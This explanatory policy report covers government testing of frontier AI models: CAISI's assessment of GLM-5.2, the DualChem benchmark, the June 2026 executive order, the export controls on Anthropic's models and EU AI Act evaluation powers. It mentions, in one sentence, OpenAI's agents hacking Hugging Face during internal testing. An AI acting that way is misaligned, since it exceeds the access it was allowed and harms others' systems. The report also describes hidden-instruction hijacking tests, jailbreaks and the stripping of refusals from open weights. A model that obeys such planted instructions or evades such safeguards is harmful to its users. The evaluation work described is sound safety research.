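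The centre leads only unclassified evaluations. For classified knowledge, it relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government that it convenes. The centre also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. Their evaluators can join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

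Suppose Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, gives a long, confident answer about a nerve agent. The centre's own staff can record that it answered and in how much detail. Someone who knows from classified work where such projects usually fail can judge whether the answer would help an attacker. A false answer that sounds expert might even hinder the attacker.

### One Chinese model, tested in public

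The centre needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026, and that summer it evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the whole procedure.

The staff downloaded the model's parameters from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. To check their set-up, they reproduced two test scores that Z.ai had published. They accessed the American models through online services. In the ability tests, these models ran without the external filters that apply to ordinary customers.

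The table gives most of the results, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: writing attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
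| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025: school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The mathematics and GPQA rows hardly distinguish the models, since all of them get nearly everything right. The scores differ more in hacking and on PortBench.

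CAISI combined such scores into one number using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. On the scale of CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance from 50% to about 91%. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 sets of tests.

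On that scale GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. With a single number for ability, a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in programming can get the same score as a model with the opposite strengths, though the separate scale for hacking helps with this.

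The effort spent on elicitation also affects these gaps. CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens per task in the hacking puzzles and PortBench. The weighting counts rereading earlier text for very little, so the limit isn't directly comparable with AISI's 100 million ordinary tokens. Still, AISI found that larger token budgets bring out more ability, which gives some reason to treat all the scores as minimums, including those of the American models.

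GLM-5.2 had mixed results in the tests of security and safeguards. In one test, it worked as an office assistant while an attacker hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

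CAISI then sent the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It refused most of them, even when the testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for working attack code without mentioning malicious intent. GLM-5.2's safeguards evidently respond more to stated intent than to the task itself. The model also answered more of the sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. The biology test did not measure whether the answers were correct, which the taskforce's specialists could help assess.

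All these tests left the model's trained refusals in place. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove those refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Measurement and trade policy

The administration has an interest in Chinese models doing badly. The centre's mission includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the centre for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the GLM-5.2 assessment was meant to measure the model or to promote American ones.

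The method mostly withstands that suspicion. For the mathematics tests, the staff used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and they state that scores were 5–10% lower without it. They published their budgets, settings and margins of error. Several findings favour Z.ai, including its model's resistance to hijacking and its ranking as the best open-weight model. A report meant to promote American products would probably have left these out.

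The choice of comparisons is easier to criticise, because all the American models in the table of scores are closed. CAISI's most serious criticism of GLM-5.2's safeguards, that a user can remove them, would apply equally to an American open-weight model. Testing one alongside it would have shown how much of the difference in safeguards comes from Z.ai and how much from releasing the weights. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers, which left out any filters on Z.ai's online service. This is the right test for somebody who hosts the model, but CAISI acknowledges that customers of the service may see different behaviour.

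Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that the centre built. Buyers anywhere could use this kind of correction, whatever the motive for publishing it.

### Test questions that models have not seen

PortBench also shows why evaluators keep some tests secret. GLM-5.2 was less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which no model could have memorised from the internet. One explanation is contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. A model that can solve 60% of a test's questions without memorised answers will score about 72% if it has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions. The comparison doesn't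 prove that GLM-5.2's score was contaminated, because PortBench is also a different and harder task, and Opus 4.8's score drops sharply on it too.

In July 2026 NIST started a wider programme on this principle, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it grades models on exclusive data. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). A separate NIST division for technology testing runs the programme in what NIST calls a "sequestered testbed", where participants can't access the test data.

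Outsiders cannot check secret test questions for mistakes or bias, so they have to trust the examiner, and the questions lose their value if they leak. Testing a closed model through its developer's online service also sends the questions to the developer's computers. The centre can run open-weight models itself, which avoids this problem, but for closed models it needs either the developer's promise not to keep the questions or a secure place to run the model.

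### DualChem, a test built by a company

With so little money, the centre has good reason to let others build some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI published on 28 October as the first result of its partnership with the centre. The partnership, a cooperative research and development agreement, dates from February 2025. Under American law, a federal laboratory can put staff, equipment and facilities into such an agreement but cannot pay its partner. The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the capacity to write and check the questions.

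DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process can make a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests mostly used plainly harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even that accuracy would be of limited help to a novice attempting something complicated. If a project depends on five independent answers and each is right 67% of the time, all five will be right only about 14% of the time. At 90% accuracy the figure would be 59%, so moderate gains in accuracy can make a model much more useful to someone who intends harm. A novice who can check answers elsewhere would do better than these figures suggest.

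The models were worse at judging risk than at chemistry. Their ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and when they did recognise a question as potentially dual-use, they usually still answered it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. To fix this, a developer has to train models both to spot dangerous questions and to act on what they spot.

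DualChem measures what models know and when they refuse. Sehwag describes it as a study of uplift, but strictly it isn't one, because it doesn't compare groups of volunteers. The centre's draft guidance on uplift studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

Scale says it could easily build more tests of this kind in any field the government cares about. That would give the centre far more tests than it could write alone, but Scale also sells evaluation services to private companies. The centre would need enough specialists of its own to judge whether a partner's questions are good. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says analysing the results and making policy decisions must remain the government's job.

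The centre has also started to connect its testing to federal purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main buying agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI for USAi, a shared federal platform.

### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, which set up a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Senator Budd's office cited the Journal's story in its June letter, and by August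 Congress was asking why the reports had stopped.

The halt was not complete, and ABC News somewhat overstates it in writing that the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. The centre's joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI also became public, as did guidance on uplift studies and on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese, and the centre has released no comparable series of reports on new American models. This choice of models to report on is better evidence of a political slant than anything in the GLM-5.2 tests.

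The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the White House's unpublished testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three unnamed senior officials at the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By this account, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre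 six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the director's job.

There is a decent case for bringing the testers closer to the White House. If they find that a model can hack into power stations, somebody has to decide quickly what to do, and a small unit in the Commerce Department may struggle to be heard. But the move gives critics more reason to fear that the centre will soften its findings. After what happened to Burns, the staff have reason to think connections to the wrong company can end a career there.

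Some secrecy is justified too. Developers would be reluctant to hand over unreleased products if their rivals could read about them, and attack methods need to stay private, as AISI's do. Car safety testing has no real equivalent of this problem. As ABC News points out, the government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards, without revealing how to build a weapon.

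But a government can publish a good deal without giving attackers instructions. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes Mythos Preview's scores for writing attack code with its external filters off, and a score such as 57.2 doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. The centre could do the same for each American model after its release, publishing the scores, the effort behind them and whether the developer fixed the faults that testers found before launch. A poor score might reduce a developer's sales, and under a voluntary system the developer could respond by withholding its next model from testing. Congress could address this by requiring both testing and publication of the results, which would go well beyond giving the centre a permanent place in law.

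## The June 2026 executive order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The testers in London and at NIST can warn a developer that a model looks dangerous, but they can't keep it off the market. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market. The Commerce Department relied on a separate law to do this, because the executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier left decisions about release to developers.

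### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model's skill at hacking led to the order. Mythos took over AISI's simulated network, and it can also attack real software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it can find highly complicated flaws and develop ways to exploit them, which greatly reduces the time hackers need to launch an attack. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws.

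Defenders can use the same ability to repair their own systems, so it matters who gets such a model first. A hospital that has the model a month before criminals do can fix many of the flaws they would have found. Some developers were already releasing models in stages for this reason. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives trusted defenders a model before the wider public. The institute sees the order as a way to standardise that practice.

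### The text of the order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to create a test and an accompanying procedure.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agencies must consult NIST when they design the process, but the director does not have to consult it on the decision. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model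 that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside the order.

Under the order's "voluntary framework", a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect the developer's secrets, and the two sides can choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might use covered models for defence.

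The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they can then have it before the public does. If the developer of Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, hands it over on 1 March, the partners could get it on 31 March and the public perhaps some weeks later.

A draft from May allowed a wait of up to 90 days, longer than in the signed order, and some industry officials wanted to cut it to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For a developer that releases a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would take up three quarters of the time between releases, a 30-day wait a quarter, and a 14-day wait about 12%.

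Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Lawyers at Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*) found no penalty for staying out of the framework, but warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorising them, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

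The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic understood it as an order to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the later lawsuit over the framework, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

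The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

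Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It said that the government had known about these flaws before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a jailbreak can be more serious than the first few answers it produces. Testers could have settled much of the disagreement by trying the same jailbreak on harder targets and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's. The centre at NIST already had an agreement with Anthropic that would have allowed this. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The classified benchmark was not due until August. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House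 committee that agencies had not reviewed the move together and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a passage on Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Fable 5, the weaker model, remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days.

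The government has not publicly explained what changed between the first letter and the last. Anthropic may have fixed the jailbreak, or officials may have valued its promise about future releases. Another developer trying to avoid a similar letter would need to know which of these mattered.

### An export law for a model on a server

The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters usually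 stop chip exports to particular customers in China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

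Neither ground fits very well. Most users never receive a copy of a model, but send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, the Commerce bureau did not treat such remote use of software as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The second ground applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, including Canada. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

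The government's case has some merit. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least facially plausible, and suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the Commerce Department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. But a theory about dangerous answers would more easily justify blocking those answers than barring a Canadian office from using the model at all. Commerce dropped the controls after 18 days, which left a court little time to rule on the theory, so the department could try it again.

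### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI received no such letter. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial reprieve for Mythos, it launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch and that the company didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

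OpenAI's wait of about two weeks was shorter than the order's 30 days, and it did much less damage than Anthropic's shutdown because customers weren't losing a service they already depended on. This is a good argument for reviewing models before release, even for people who think the Anthropic case was badly handled.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress in August, makes the fuller argument. It says that no single step creates a licence, but in practice the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On this view, the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to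 other companies. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, which had refused a request.

Conner thinks any president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to doing it without rules. Without them, the administration could, for example, make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave the other out, and nobody would know. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

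A supporter of the administration can reply that a licence is permission a company must have before it sells, and that no law requires one here. Trump's order disclaims any such requirement. The export controls came after Anthropic had released Fable without seeking permission, and they ended within three weeks. OpenAI had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and the industry already used staged release for defenders before the order. Developers of less advanced models, who make up most of the industry, can carry on as before.

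The reply is right about the law but less convincing about how companies have to behave. A request is voluntary if a company can refuse it without being punished. By Sacks's own account, Anthropic refused one and received the letter. A single case is weak evidence of a system, and Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, so another company might have been treated more leniently. Still, a developer planning a launch would be reckless to assume that. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description for the few companies with the strongest closed models.

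For those companies, it is in some ways worse than an ordinary licence, because a drug maker knows roughly what evidence the regulator wants and can appeal against a refusal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the order for starting to develop a benchmark, which a workable mandatory system would need. A known threshold would at least make official decisions more predictable, but the administration has not released even the unclassified rules.

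### The secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this on 3 August without giving details, and the White House went through the document with companies the next day. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those who would know its contents.

Some of the framework leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the 30-day review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.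 This reduces the risk of testing one version and releasing another, but gives a developer little time to fix a serious fault if the government finds it just before launch.

Axios also reported that the framework leaves out open models and explicitly avoids restricting them after release. A practical reason is that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a voluntary American process has no leverage over a Chinese developer. But because open-weight models can't be recalled, checking an American one before release is more valuable than checking a closed model, which its developer can switch off in an evening, as Anthropic did.

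The Protect Democracy Project asked for the documents on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its complaint asked the court to speed up the release because the information would soon be out of date. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and each might go through a review whose rules the public could not see. Congress also had to decide soon whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information about security flaws. Protect Democracy requested records such as the framework's text, the terms of participation and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmark or its threshold. It noted that the framework itself seemed to be unclassified. An official had reportedly acknowledged this in August, adding that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" such things to everyone.

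The government agreed in September to a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October it refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another seven pages are a May draft of the executive order, and the government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the programme. This is unusual, because a president's order normally relies on powers that the constitution or a statute already provides.

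The other 28 records are messages in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners they may give a covered model before release. The government says it took the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began approving partners the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was finished.

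Among other exemptions, the government claimed the one for national security, which covers only information that officials have properly classified. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps somebody classified the document later, or the remark was careless. The case for withholding the customer lists is stronger, because thieves could use them to target organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool. That does not explain why the government needs to hide the procedure. By early December, no court ruling on the exemptions had become public, and the framework was still secret.

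### Who checks the NSA

The secrecy makes it more important that someone outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu's reading is probably right, because the order names nobody else to apply the standard. The wording is slightly ambiguous, though, since the "determination" it gives the director could mean only setting the standard.

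The NSA could get this wrong without any bad intent. AISI found that models do better on hacking tests when they have a bigger computing budget. If the NSA tests with too small a budget, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold and skip the review. If it sets the threshold too low, it will delay models that pose little danger. The developer sees only its own result and has no standing to question how the NSA tested its rivals.

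Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure buildings, cleared staff and cyber experience, and they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water utility, for example, could tell whether it qualifies.

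Publishing the criteria would be easy and would answer much of Conner's worry about favouritism. The assessors would add time and expense, as Liu acknowledges, but they would be far more useful than asking the NSA to review its own work. But Liu would have the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, choose the centres, which already hold contracts with the department. Although the assessors would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, they would depend for much of their income on the organisation they were supposed to check. Laboratories with a different sponsor, such as those of the Energy Department, would be a better choice, especially if they could send a dissenting view to Congress.

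### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

A few days before the letter of 12 June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that the essay also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which Anthropic did not have when the government blocked its models.

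In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

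Under the June order, officials can test a finished model. If the government's power moved from release to training, officials would have to justify blocking training with evidence from earlier models, tests during training and the state of the developer's safeguards. That evidence is less certain and leaves more room for the favouritism that Amodei fears. There is still a strong reason to act early, because a finished model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

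Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees, often by hindering their competitors. Amodei's plan could have that effect. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of income for a company earning $10 billion, but 10% for one earning $100 million. A law that applied only to the few leading developers would avoid most of this problem, and the waiting period would slow Anthropic too. The charge would be stronger if Congress set the threshold low or let the big companies choose the assessors.

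Sacks had also defended the June letter, which blocked a model even though there was no statutory test, no independent assessor and no public explanation. Anthropic would have some influence over the rules in a law like Amodei's, as any company does when it lobbies Congress. But its smaller competitors could read those rules and challenge them in court, which they cannot do with a framework that only the invited companies have seen.

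## The European AI Office and its legal power to evaluate models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials demand access to a model for testing and fine a developer that refuses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

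Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Enforcement started on schedule on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), even though the EU had just postponed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

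### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a much wider range than the hacking abilities that the American executive order covers.

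Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as its measured abilities, number of users and access to tools.

The usual estimate of training computation is:

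operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. If Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.6 times the threshold. With 100 billion parameters and the same data, it would have taken about 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

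Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A version of Juniper that used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token would need 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, but can't do one for the NSA's benchmark, which is classified. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argues that more efficient training, reinforcement learning, and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) weaken the threshold. The threshold also leaves out the computation used to run a model after training, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests.

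The Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest its status by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, but it must first find out what the model can do.

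### From a request for documents to a recall

All four of the main powers became usable on 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What normally comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | No earlier step needed |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Consultation of the member states' AI Board, and either inadequate answers under Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate |
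| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Usually a structured dialogue with the developer |
| 101 | Fine the developer | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply |

Suppose the AI Office suspects that Juniper's developer left its nerve-agent filter off for six weeks. The office can first request the logs under Article 91, and the developer can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also go straight to an evaluation if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a "qualified alert" from its panel of scientists.

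*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. They can request as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds for the service. These rules would solve several problems that Charnock and colleagues found in voluntary testing, such as query limits, but they do not specify who pays for the computing.

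The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. This would help keep test questions secret, which the American centre finds difficult with closed models.

Officials can run the evaluation themselves or appoint independent experts. Before appointing an expert, they must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule the expert out. That seems sensible, since many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies, but a developer could use the contract to challenge the choice.

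If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can use Article 93 to make the developer reduce the risk. It usually talks to the developer first. The developer can then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs evidence that the developer has probably broken the Act to do this, so it could not order interim measures just because a model had alarming capabilities.

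Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with €100 million could in principle pay €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new step in an investigation restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

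The Act does not require developers to submit every new model for evaluation before release. AISI and the American centre arrange such access by agreement with developers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could claim that the AI Office has no right to see such a model until it is released. The Commission can also use interim measures to keep a model off the market, which suggests that it expects to act earlier in some cases. A court may have to settle the question.

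### Staff, scientists and contractors

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has since advertised 40 posts, but Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says two units of the AI Office will share them.

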